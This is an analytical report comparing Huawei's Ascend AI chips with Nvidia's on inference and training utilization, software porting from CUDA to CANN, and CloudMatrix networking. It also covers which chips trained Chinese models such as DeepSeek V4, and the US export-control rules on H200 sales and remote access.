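The best-known figure for Huawei's chips in use comes from a social media post. Soon after Huawei began offering a version of DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud service in January 2025, Yuchen Jin wrote on X that the Ascend 910C achieved 60 per cent of the H100's performance in inference. He added that hand-written kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, would raise it further. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* quotes the post and describes Jin as an AI industry figure. He based the number on developers' experience, but in the quoted text he doesn't name a developer, model, number format or response time.

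Several reports attributed the 60 per cent figure to DeepSeek. According to The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia*, the WeChat account AGIHunt credited it to DeepSeek's own research. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* also referred to testing by DeepSeek and described Jin as working there. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* still attributed the figure to DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have published any such test, so the figure is better read as a developer's rule of thumb from early 2025.

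On paper, the 910C has 752 TFLOPS, 76 per cent of the H100's 989. If Jin's figure of 60 per cent was right and arithmetic limited the speed, the 910C achieved about four fifths of the H100's u, much as Biren's BR104 did against the A100 in MLPerf. But memory bandwidth usually matters more when a model generates its answer, and the 910C has 3.2 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35. If bandwidth was the limit, 60 per cent would mean that the 910C used its bandwidth less than two thirds as well as the H100. Nobody can tell which reading is correct without knowing the workload.

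### Huawei's measurements with DeepSeek-R1

Huawei has published much more detailed results, which are also more flattering. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the full DeepSeek-R1 on a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. They work for Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, and one of them, Heng Liao, presented the Da Vinci core in 2019. The team used 96 chips for prefill, in which the model reads the prompt, and 160 for decode, in which it writes the answer.

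The table gives speeds in tokens per second per chip, where a token is a word or part of a word. The Nvidia figures come from other groups' publications. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models.

| Stage | Ascend 910C | H100 with SGLang | H800 with DeepSeek's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, ordinary conditions | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Prefill, work spread ideally over the chips | 6,688 (projected) | 7,417 (projected) | 7,839 (possibly near ideal) |
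| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 to 2,325 |

In both stages the 910C ran at about 90 per cent of the H100's speed, although its peak is only 76 per cent as high. By Huawei's account, it therefore achieves a larger share of its peak than the H100 does.

A rough calculation shows how much of its peak speed each chip uses. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 74 billion operations per token. At 5,655 tokens per second, the 910C performs about 420 trillion useful operations per second, which is 28 per cent of its 8-bit peak of roughly 1,500 trillion. The H100 reaches 24 per cent. In decode, the shares fall to about 10 and 8 per cent. The true shares are somewhat higher because the estimate leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. Still, both chips leave most of their arithmetic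 capacity unused, and comparing their peak speeds is a poor guide to decode performance on either.

The comparison has weak points. Huawei didn't run the H100 itself, and the conditions differed. During decoding, each Ascend chip handled 96 requests at a time and produced a token for each request every 49 milliseconds, while the H100 handled 128 and took about 56 milliseconds. The Ascend chips calculated with 8-bit integers because they lack native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. This seems to have had little effect on accuracy, since the converted model scored close to DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. Huawei's engineers also wrote kernels specifically for this model, which few customers could do.

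This may be why Huawei's figure is so much higher than Jin's. If the two figures describe similar work, the same chip delivers about 50% more performance when experts program it, and that gain would come from software rather than chip design or manufacturing.

### Utilization in training

Huawei's main published training result is 30.0 per cent utilization on about 6,000 Ascend chips, reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper on its language model of the same name. Utilization here is the share of the chips' peak computing capacity used for calculations the model needs, so it falls when chips wait, exchange data or repeat a calculation to save memory.

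Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This reduces computation but creates much more traffic between chips. Huawei used simulations of its hardware to choose the model's dimensions, so a model designed for Nvidia chips might run less efficiently on Huawei's.

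The same utilization rate can mean different amounts of useful work on different versions of the Ascend 910B. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists a version with 20 matrix cores and 295 TFLOPS, while *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes one with 24 cores and 376 TFLOPS. At 30 per cent utilization, the first would do 88 TFLOPS of useful work and the second 113. Huawei may sell dies with a few faulty cores as the slower version.

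Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, modelled how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's GB300. The GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Its advantage grows to between eight and ten times in training, which implies that the Ascend achieves roughly 50 to 60 per cent of Nvidia's utilisation. In inference the advantage shrinks to about three times, because the GB300 has only twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip. Cunningham considers that reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training large models.

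These ratios are estimates, and the one for training relies on Huawei's own 30 per cent figure. Huawei also says it cut daily training failures by 70 per cent and raised utilization 1.5-fold, but Cunningham points out that it gave no baseline for either claim. DeepSeek reportedly couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers present.

### What outside users found

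The most detailed independent account, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026), is discouraging. It describes running two large models on 16 Ascend 910 devices at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. One was a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that graded other models' answers, and the other could read images as well as text.

Neither model worked at first. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Some faults in the original code caused crashes, and one silently corrupted the model's output whenever its layers were split between two groups of chips. He also switched off several features meant to increase speed, because the results were wrong when they were on.

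With those changes, the models gave correct answers, but the service remained fragile. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams, and with six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its former speed. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes reported errors that stopped the program, so Yu added a monitor that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

Software seems to have caused these errors, though broken hardware could cause similar ones. The error message in Yu's logs was that an instruction had tried to use a memory address outside the permitted range, and the errors appeared with particular loads and data sizes. A damaged chip would more likely fail regardless of the data's shape. Yu blames rare cases that Huawei's library of operations doesn't handle properly.

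His study has no Nvidia system for comparison, so it can't show what share of an H100's speed the Ascend reached. He also deliberately picked models that use the newest and least tested features. Still, his study contradicts the claim by Zuo and colleagues that Huawei's tools make moving existing programs "almost friction-free".

SemiAnalysis formed a better impression of the newer Ascend 950DT. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that only Nvidia's software and Huawei's CANN could run it well from the first day. A year earlier, only Nvidia's software could do this with DeepSeek's previous models. Huawei's engineers had prepared for V4, so the result is good evidence of how CANN handles an important Chinese model, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a small laboratory's unusual model. Shan and colleagues planned to compare the Huawei chip with Nvidia's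 H200 and B200 on the same benchmark, but SemiAnalysis hadn't listed such a comparison by 23 June 2026.

For other Chinese companies' chips, recent public evidence seems to be mostly sales figures. Cunningham puts Cambricon's shipments at an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025 and Biren's deployed chips at more than 10,000, but gives no measured speeds for either. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips in general as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Each company also has its own software and number formats, so a fix for Cambricon's chips usually doesn't work on Huawei's.

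### Matrix arithmetic and everything else

Some of the shortfall does come from architecture. Ascend chips are stronger at matrix multiplication than at the simpler operations that their vector units handle. *AscendFHE* (2026), a paper on calculating with encrypted data, reports that an Ascend 910B has 39 per cent of the peak speed of the plug-in H100 for 16-bit matrices, but only 18 per cent for adding 32-bit integers. This difference matters less for AI, which depends on integers far less than encryption does. But u would still fall if an operation kept the matrix cores waiting for the vector units.

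HiSilicon has improved the balance between vector and matrix speed. According to *Ascend to Science*, vector speed for 32-bit numbers rose from 2 TFLOPS in the first Ascend 910 to 9.2 in the slower version of the 910B, while matrix speed rose by only 15 per cent.

Like the 910B, the 910C needs fewer operations per byte of data read from memory than the H100 to run at its peak, so it can keep its arithmetic units busy on work that does slightly less computation per byte. Memory bandwidth is therefore not an architectural weakness of the 910C relative to the H100.

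### Moving one operation from CUDA to CANN

CUDA programs use a model called SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads". The programmer writes instructions for one small task, a thread, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD, "single instruction, multiple data", in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers and the programmer has to put the block in place first.

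Suppose a developer wants to add two lists of 1,048,576 16-bit numbers. In CUDA, the developer starts one thread for each position in the lists. Each thread works out its position, reads the two numbers there, adds them and writes the result. When a group of threads has to wait for memory, the chip automatically switches to another group.

On the first Ascend 910, the developer has to plan the traffic:

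1. Divide the lists among the 32 cores, so that each handles 32,768 positions.
2. Check that the data fit into the core's vector buffer, which holds 256 kilobytes. Each position needs six bytes for two inputs and one result, so a core's share takes 192 kilobytes.
3. Cut the share into two halves, so that the core can load the second while it adds the first. Otherwise the vector unit would sit idle during every transfer.
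4. Write separate instructions for copying a half in, adding it and copying the result out, with signals that stop each step from starting too early.
5. Add a special case for lists that don't divide evenly.
6. Compare the results with the CUDA version, then measure the speed and try other block sizes.

Addition is one of the easiest operations to program on an Ascend chip. The attention operation in a language model is harder because it alternates between matrix multiplications and functions applied to rows. Recent Ascend chips have separate matrix and vector cores that can each run their own code, so the developer may have to write two programs that work together and keep both kinds of core busy.

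Most developers avoid this work by calling ready-made operations. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training a model for images and text on Ascend chips, matches each layer of CUDA with a counterpart in CANN. Nvidia's library of ready-made operations is cuDNN and Huawei's is aclNN, and both companies offer a lower-level language for writing new ones. Developers run into trouble when a model needs an operation, or a combination of operations, that Huawei's library doesn't cover. *MindVL* warns that simply adapting CUDA-based training software takes a lot of effort and loses speed.

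Automatic tools for producing kernels help less on Ascend chips than on Nvidia chips. The Triton language lets developers write kernels without managing every detail of the hardware, but *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* reports that Triton's Ascend version produces far slower matrix operations than Huawei's own library. In Yu's installation, the compiler PyTorch normally uses to combine several operations into one fast kernel didn't support Ascend chips.

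The Ascend 950 has two hardware changes that address problems earlier generations left to programmers. The first is support for SIMT as well as SIMD, which lets developers keep the thread structure of many CUDA kernels. This should help most when a program reads scattered memory locations. Developers still have to translate the code and tune it again, because the chip's memories differ from Nvidia's in size and speed, and matrix multiplication still runs on Huawei's own matrix cores. HiSilicon also added a separate communication engine, so the computing cores no longer spend time passing data to other chips.

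### CloudMatrix: 384 chips with full bandwidth

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 chips in one rack so closely that software can treat them almost as one large chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same with 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for switches.

Each group of eight chips has seven switches on its board, each with one link to each of 16 larger switches. Every larger switch has 48 ports, one for each of the 48 groups. The links leaving a group can carry as much data as its chips can send, so the network is non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can transmit at full speed at the same time. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between groups than within a group.

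Each Ascend chip has a network bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's. But Nvidia's B200 computes about three times as fast as the 910C, so the 910C has more bandwidth relative to its computing speed. Nvidia's bandwidth also drops sharply between racks, to 100 gigabytes per second per chip according to Epoch AI. A job that needs 200 chips can run inside one CloudMatrix but has to be split across Nvidia racks.

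Mixture-of-experts models benefit most. In Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1, the decode chips contained 320 dies and each die held exactly one expert, so no die had to work through several in turn. The network carried each token to the dies it needed. Engineers often hide the delay from this traffic by calculating on one half of a batch while the other half is in transit. This technique improved Huawei's decode performance by less than 10 per cent, compared with a reported 35 per cent on H100 clusters. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to Huawei's faster network, which leaves less waiting time to hide.

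They also tested the network directly. The system can store intermediate results from earlier prompts and reuse them. Fetching these results through the fast network made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast as fetching them through the ordinary data-centre network. Only the network changed, so it clearly caused the gain. Networking therefore doesn't seem to be the 910C's bottleneck in inference.

In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate that Huawei's system has a peak of 300 PFLOPS, almost double that of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, with 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It draws 4.1 times the power, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing. They argue that China can supply the extra power because since 2011 it has added as much electricity capacity as the entire American grid has.

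Chips are harder to obtain than electricity. Each chip has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so one CloudMatrix contains 768 dies and 3,072 stacks, compared with 144 dies and 576 stacks in an NVL72. Huawei therefore uses more than five times as many scarce parts to get less than twice the computing power. A good network lets the parts work together, but it can't reduce the number Huawei has to obtain.

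The design also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every Ascend chip, which turn electrical signals into light for the longer links. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because the optical parts were too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. Nvidia could evidently design such a network, but it needed one less because its chips were faster.

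### The SuperPoD's layered network

Huawei plans to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the last quarter of 2026. It connects up to 8,192 chips, too many for a non-blocking network, so Huawei arranges them in layers. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and additional switches connect eight pods.

Huawei advertises a bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second for each chip in the SuperPoD. Epoch AI explains that this is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and that congestion may slow data on its way to a distant chip. Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how well the SuperPoD would handle a job spread over all its chips.

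The layered network suits work in which the heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. For example, a company could run hundreds of separate copies of a model, each in its own part of the system. Models with many experts may also run well, because their chips exchange very small messages, so the number of messages a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Large training runs are harder because the chips have to exchange updates throughout, and a slow link can delay the rest. Placing the work carefully can reduce these delays. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says that grouping its domestic chips into tightly connected clusters raised training throughput by about 30 per cent, according to Cunningham.

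Larger systems have more frequent failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a system of 72 chips would have a failure about every 25 days, one of 384 chips about every five days, and one of 8,192 chips a little over every five hours, not counting failures of switches and transceivers. When a chip fails, a service that answers users can send requests to other chips, but a training run may have to stop and restart from its last saved state. In the Tom's Hardware article that described him as affiliated with DeepSeek, Jin called long-term training reliability a critical weakness of Chinese processors.

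### Whether software counts as design

Design capability can mean the ability to design silicon alone, or the ability to design silicon, software and systems that work together. There is a good case for including software. HiSilicon decides which tasks the chip handles and which it leaves to programmers, and the SIMT support in the 950 changed that division. Buyers also pay for useful work, which a chip can't do without its software.

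But poor software is weak evidence that Chinese engineers can't design chips. Huawei can improve its CANN software after a chip has left the factory, without a foundry or an import licence. Customers and volunteers also write part of the code, and Huawei began opening CANN's source code to them in August 2025.

On the narrow definition, the measurements show no large design handicap. Running software written by Huawei's specialists, the 910C reached 90 per cent of the H100's inference speed, though its peak speed is only 76 per cent of the H100's. Even if Huawei chose a test that favoured its chip, a badly designed chip could hardly have come so close. The 910C's weaker vector units and lack of an 8-bit floating-point format are faults, though HiSilicon has since added the format.

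On the broad definition, Huawei is behind, but how far depends on the user. Huawei's own specialists lose little in inference. Ordinary developers may get only two thirds as much from the same chip as those specialists do, if Jin's figure and Huawei's are comparable. In training, the Ascend's u may be half of Nvidia's. CloudMatrix offsets some of this, because its network is as good as Nvidia's in some respects and connects more chips. A twofold loss is serious, but much smaller than the roughly 25-fold gap that Epoch AI estimates between the total peak computing power of the two companies' 2026 output.

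The software gap also exists partly because leading AI laboratories push large numbers of Nvidia's chips to their limits and Nvidia's engineers learn about faults from them. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei as they move more work to its Ascend chips, but that this process is still at an early stage. Huawei also can't yet make enough chips, which limits the faults the laboratories can find.

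## Which chips Chinese frontier models were trained on

Chinese developers trained over 90 per cent of their notable language models on Western hardware, mostly Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman reached this figure from Epoch AI's data on 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Some of these models were joint projects with American, British or Australian institutions, so their developers could use chips abroad. A clear majority of the other models were also trained on Nvidia chips.

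The count reflects past supply more than what developers would choose today. Until October 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, while Huawei had lost access to its foundry in 2020 and did not release the Ascend 910B until 2022. Public records since 2022 probably overstate the share of Chinese hardware, because companies have good reason to publicize training on Chinese chips and to hide training on smuggled ones.

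The evidence for 2026 is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still largely trained their models on Nvidia chips and then ran them on a growing number of domestic ones.

Claims about a model's hardware often omit whether the chips were used to pre-train, post-train or run the model. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words, usually takes most of the computing. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions or adapts it to a particular field, often with far less data. A chip that can run or post-train a model may still be unsuitable for pre-training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

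### DeepSeek's V3, R2 and V4

DeepSeek became famous for its models V3 and R1. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

DeepSeek then reportedly tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman mentioned unconfirmed social media posts claiming it had succeeded. But 4o4 AI, summarizing an article in The Register, later reported that DeepSeek ran into problems with chip quality, slow connections between chips and immature software, and went back to Nvidia for training.

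Unreliable chips could result from poor manufacturing or a design error, while slow connections and immature software are faults of the wider system. Outsiders would need to know the number of chips, their failure rate and the point where the run broke down to judge how much each fault contributed. The failed attempt is good evidence that Ascend systems were hard to train on in 2025, but weak evidence that HiSilicon's chip design was the reason.

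Accounts conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors, and Tom's Hardware also wrote that DeepSeek trained the model on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Daily Star, gives Huawei's narrower claim that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two versions. DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and Quartz (2026) described the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips as unknown. An unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls, but Reuters couldn't establish how the official knew.

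*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, says the company tested a method of overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and measured a speedup of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference. This shows that DeepSeek had working Ascend code for running the model, but not that it pre-trained V4 on Ascend.

The passages on training describe Nvidia hardware. The backward pass is the part of training that calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. DeepSeek's engineers wanted it to give exactly the same result every time, so they gave each "SM" its own buffer for partial sums. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the processor blocks on its chips, whereas Ascend chips have Da Vinci cores. The engineers also checked new kernels bit by bit against versions written by hand in CUDA, and built the training framework on the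 one they had developed for V3.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have put so much work into training code for Nvidia chips unless it used them for much of the training. Huawei's claim about V4-Flash can still be true, because DeepSeek could have written separate code for the part it ran on Ascend. The reports that DeepSeek trained all of V4 on Ascend are much harder to reconcile with the technical report.

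### Models credited to Chinese chips

In January 2024, the speech-recognition company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware. A year later it released a reasoning model, Spark X1, which it claimed was also trained entirely on Chinese hardware. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei sent engineers to iFlytek, Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code from CUDA to CANN, so these customers had more help than an ordinary buyer would get.

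Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra MoE, which is better documented, on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. If these were the faster version of the 910B, the cluster had a peak of about 2,300 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3. Huawei completed the run with the generation of chips that DeepSeek reportedly found unworkable. Its engineers knew the hardware and had designed the model to fit it, which suggests that software and experience explain much of the difference between the two companies' results.

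Blablová and Rahman noted in 2025 that all of Huawei's disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips, while the largest runs elsewhere used hundreds of thousands. Training Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascend chips doesn't show that they would work reliably at the larger scale.

Huawei has also said that developers pre-trained more than 40 models on Ascend chips. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's count, in which fewer than 13 of the 130 models could have been trained only on Chinese hardware. Both numbers could be right if most of Huawei's 40 appeared after 2024 or were too minor for Epoch AI's sample. Huawei's total also doesn't show how large the models were, which matters because small models are much easier than frontier models to train on an unfamiliar chip.

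Press reports have also presented GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Beijing company Zhipu, as a success for Ascend. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes how the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend chips, gives a different picture. Its review of earlier work on post-training large mixture-of-experts models lists the GLM-5 report among studies closely tied to Nvidia's CUDA or Google's TPU chips, along with a 2026 report on Kimi, the model series of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The team would have had good reason to cite GLM-5 as a precedent for its own work on Ascend. A citation in another team's paper is weak evidence, and this one concerns only post-training, but it makes it less likely that GLM-5 was trained entirely on Ascend chips.

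The Shenzhen team's own result reflects well on Huawei. The team post-trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs to improve its performance in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four tests rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. The chips reached only 12 per cent utilization with the public training recipe, but the team nearly tripled this by rewriting software. However, the team fine-tuned the model on only about 10,000 examples, after some further training on specialized text, whereas DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens.

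The team also found why V4 ran badly on Ascend at first. To save work, the model compares each word with only selected parts of a long text, and this step took about a quarter of the chips' computing time. The arithmetic units were idle for most of that time because the chip was collecting scattered pieces of data. Ordinary matrix multiplication, by contrast, kept the matrix cores over 90 per cent busy. An Ascend chip is therefore at a disadvantage when a model's structure depends on irregular memory access, even if the chip's matrix units are well designed.

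The team's measurements suggest that slow connections may not be a general weakness of Ascend systems. On Huawei's CloudMatrix system, traffic between the model's experts took less than 8 per cent of total time. Other communication took about 45 per cent, mainly because of how the starting recipe divided the model among the chips. DeepSeek's complaint may have concerned an older Ascend system with a slower network.

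Another claim of independence comes from a much smaller project. The title of the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) calls the model the first image generator of its kind "trained entirely on China-developed AI accelerators", though the text calls it "among the first". The developers used 224 Hygon K100 chips in 56 servers. The claim covers only these chips, not the rest of the system. The software was compatible with ROCm, which the American company AMD developed for its own chips, and the servers exchanged data over InfiniBand, a type of network supplied mainly by Nvidia.

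Some Ascend chips contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, so a model trained on Ascend chips may depend on foreign manufacturing as well as Chinese design. Such a model would be evidence of Chinese design ability, but it wouldn't show that China can make the chips for frontier training on its own.

| Model | Training chips | Who says so | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Tom's Hardware | Training as a whole |
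| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Ascend for part of the work, number unknown | Huawei, in The Daily Star | Part of training, stage not specified |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Disputed, probably mainly Nvidia | Inferred from the training code in *DeepSeek-V4* | Training as a whole |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen (2026) | Ascend 910C | *SLAI T-Rex* | Post-training only |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mainly Nvidia | Blablová and Rahman | Alibaba's chip use in general, 2025 |
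| Kimi (Moonshot AI) and GLM-5 (Zhipu), 2026 | Systems built around CUDA or TPUs | *SLAI T-Rex* | Post-training |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Huawei | Pre-training |
| iFlytek Spark 3.5 (2024) and X1 (2025) | Chinese hardware, number not given | Reports cited by Blablová and Rahman | Training as a whole |
| JuZhou 1.0 (2026) | 224 Hygon K100s | Its developers | Training of a small image model |

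### Buying Nvidia chips

Chinese companies bought A100s until October 2022, and then A800s and H800s until October 2023. They may keep using the chips they already own. Nvidia's next product for China was the H20, a version of the H200 with much less computing power.

Blablová and Rahman estimate that legal deliveries to China in 2024 included roughly one million Nvidia chips, mostly H20s and H800s, and 200,000 Ascend 910Bs from Huawei. Most of the Nvidia chips were probably H20s, because the H800 already required a licence. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, and in July Nvidia announced that it would receive licences.

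On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire calculates that this chip has over six times the processing power of the H20. A rule published on 15 January 2026 ended the presumption that the government would refuse a licence and introduced case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and eligible chips entering the country for testing faced a 25 per cent tariff.

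Few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler spoke in July of a "very small quantity". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent received the first deliveries a month later. Each apparently had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

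By November the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

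Reuters's figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Nvidia may have recorded the rest of the sales in other quarters, it may not count chips as sold until they are delivered, or Reuters's figure may be too high.

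In December 2025 McGuire argued that Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. Beijing's behaviour since then fits a wish to protect domestic chipmakers better than an attempt to hold out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, gives the protectionist explanation in UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*.

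On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Nvidia made the decision to halt shipments, which did not change the US licensing rule. The US government has never approved sales of Blackwell chips to China.

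### Renting chips abroad, and smuggling

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. McGuire noted in December 2025 that American controls restricted who could own the chips but allowed Chinese companies to rent them through cloud services. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that leading Chinese laboratories rented Grace Blackwell systems outside China.

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that a ban on such arrangements could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue in the following year. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, that would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million chips. The estimate also includes lost sales to other customers, and part of the money would pay for networks and other equipment. But if Chinese companies had rented only a quarter of the lower number, they would have had a peak of more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, about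 as much as Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. Rented chips could therefore matter more to Chinese developers than one would expect from the number of Nvidia chips inside the country.

The US government closed much of this route on 19 November 2026, when it published a rule that took effect immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s or H200s. That is also about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would be 2.7 times the limit.

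Data centres that share work count as one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already provide more than the permitted amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A licence is also required for computing used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a foreign company can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and passing it on. Data centres may continue to run systems that only recommend products or videos, provided the chip supplier reports the arrangement.

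The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments.

The rule might not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its export regulations. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

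Smuggling violates American law and supplies few chips compared with legal imports. Blablová and Rahman estimate that smugglers brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and in September 2026 The Straits Times described the flow as modest. But a single laboratory needs far fewer chips than smugglers bring in. Twenty thousand H100s would be enough for nearly ten clusters of the size DeepSeek used for V3.

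### Domestic chips for running models

Chinese companies are moving to domestic chips faster for inference than for training. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not American chipmakers, several weeks with V4 before its release so that the software would be ready.

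The largest known plan is DeepSeek's. According to The Straits Times, the company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek alone would need about six months' production at that rate. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent and told customers that components are scarce, so demand evidently exceeds what it can deliver.

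Estimates of market share depend heavily on what is included. Nvidia held about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the share had fallen to 50 per cent. He was then lobbying for looser controls, and a steep fall supported his argument that the controls helped Chinese competitors.

In 2024 Nvidia delivered one million chips in China and Huawei delivered 200,000, giving Nvidia 83 per cent of the two companies' combined units. If all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, their combined peak speed equalled that of fewer than 170,000 H100s, compared with about 76,000 for Huawei's 910Bs. Nvidia's share of the computing power would then have been at most about 70 per cent.

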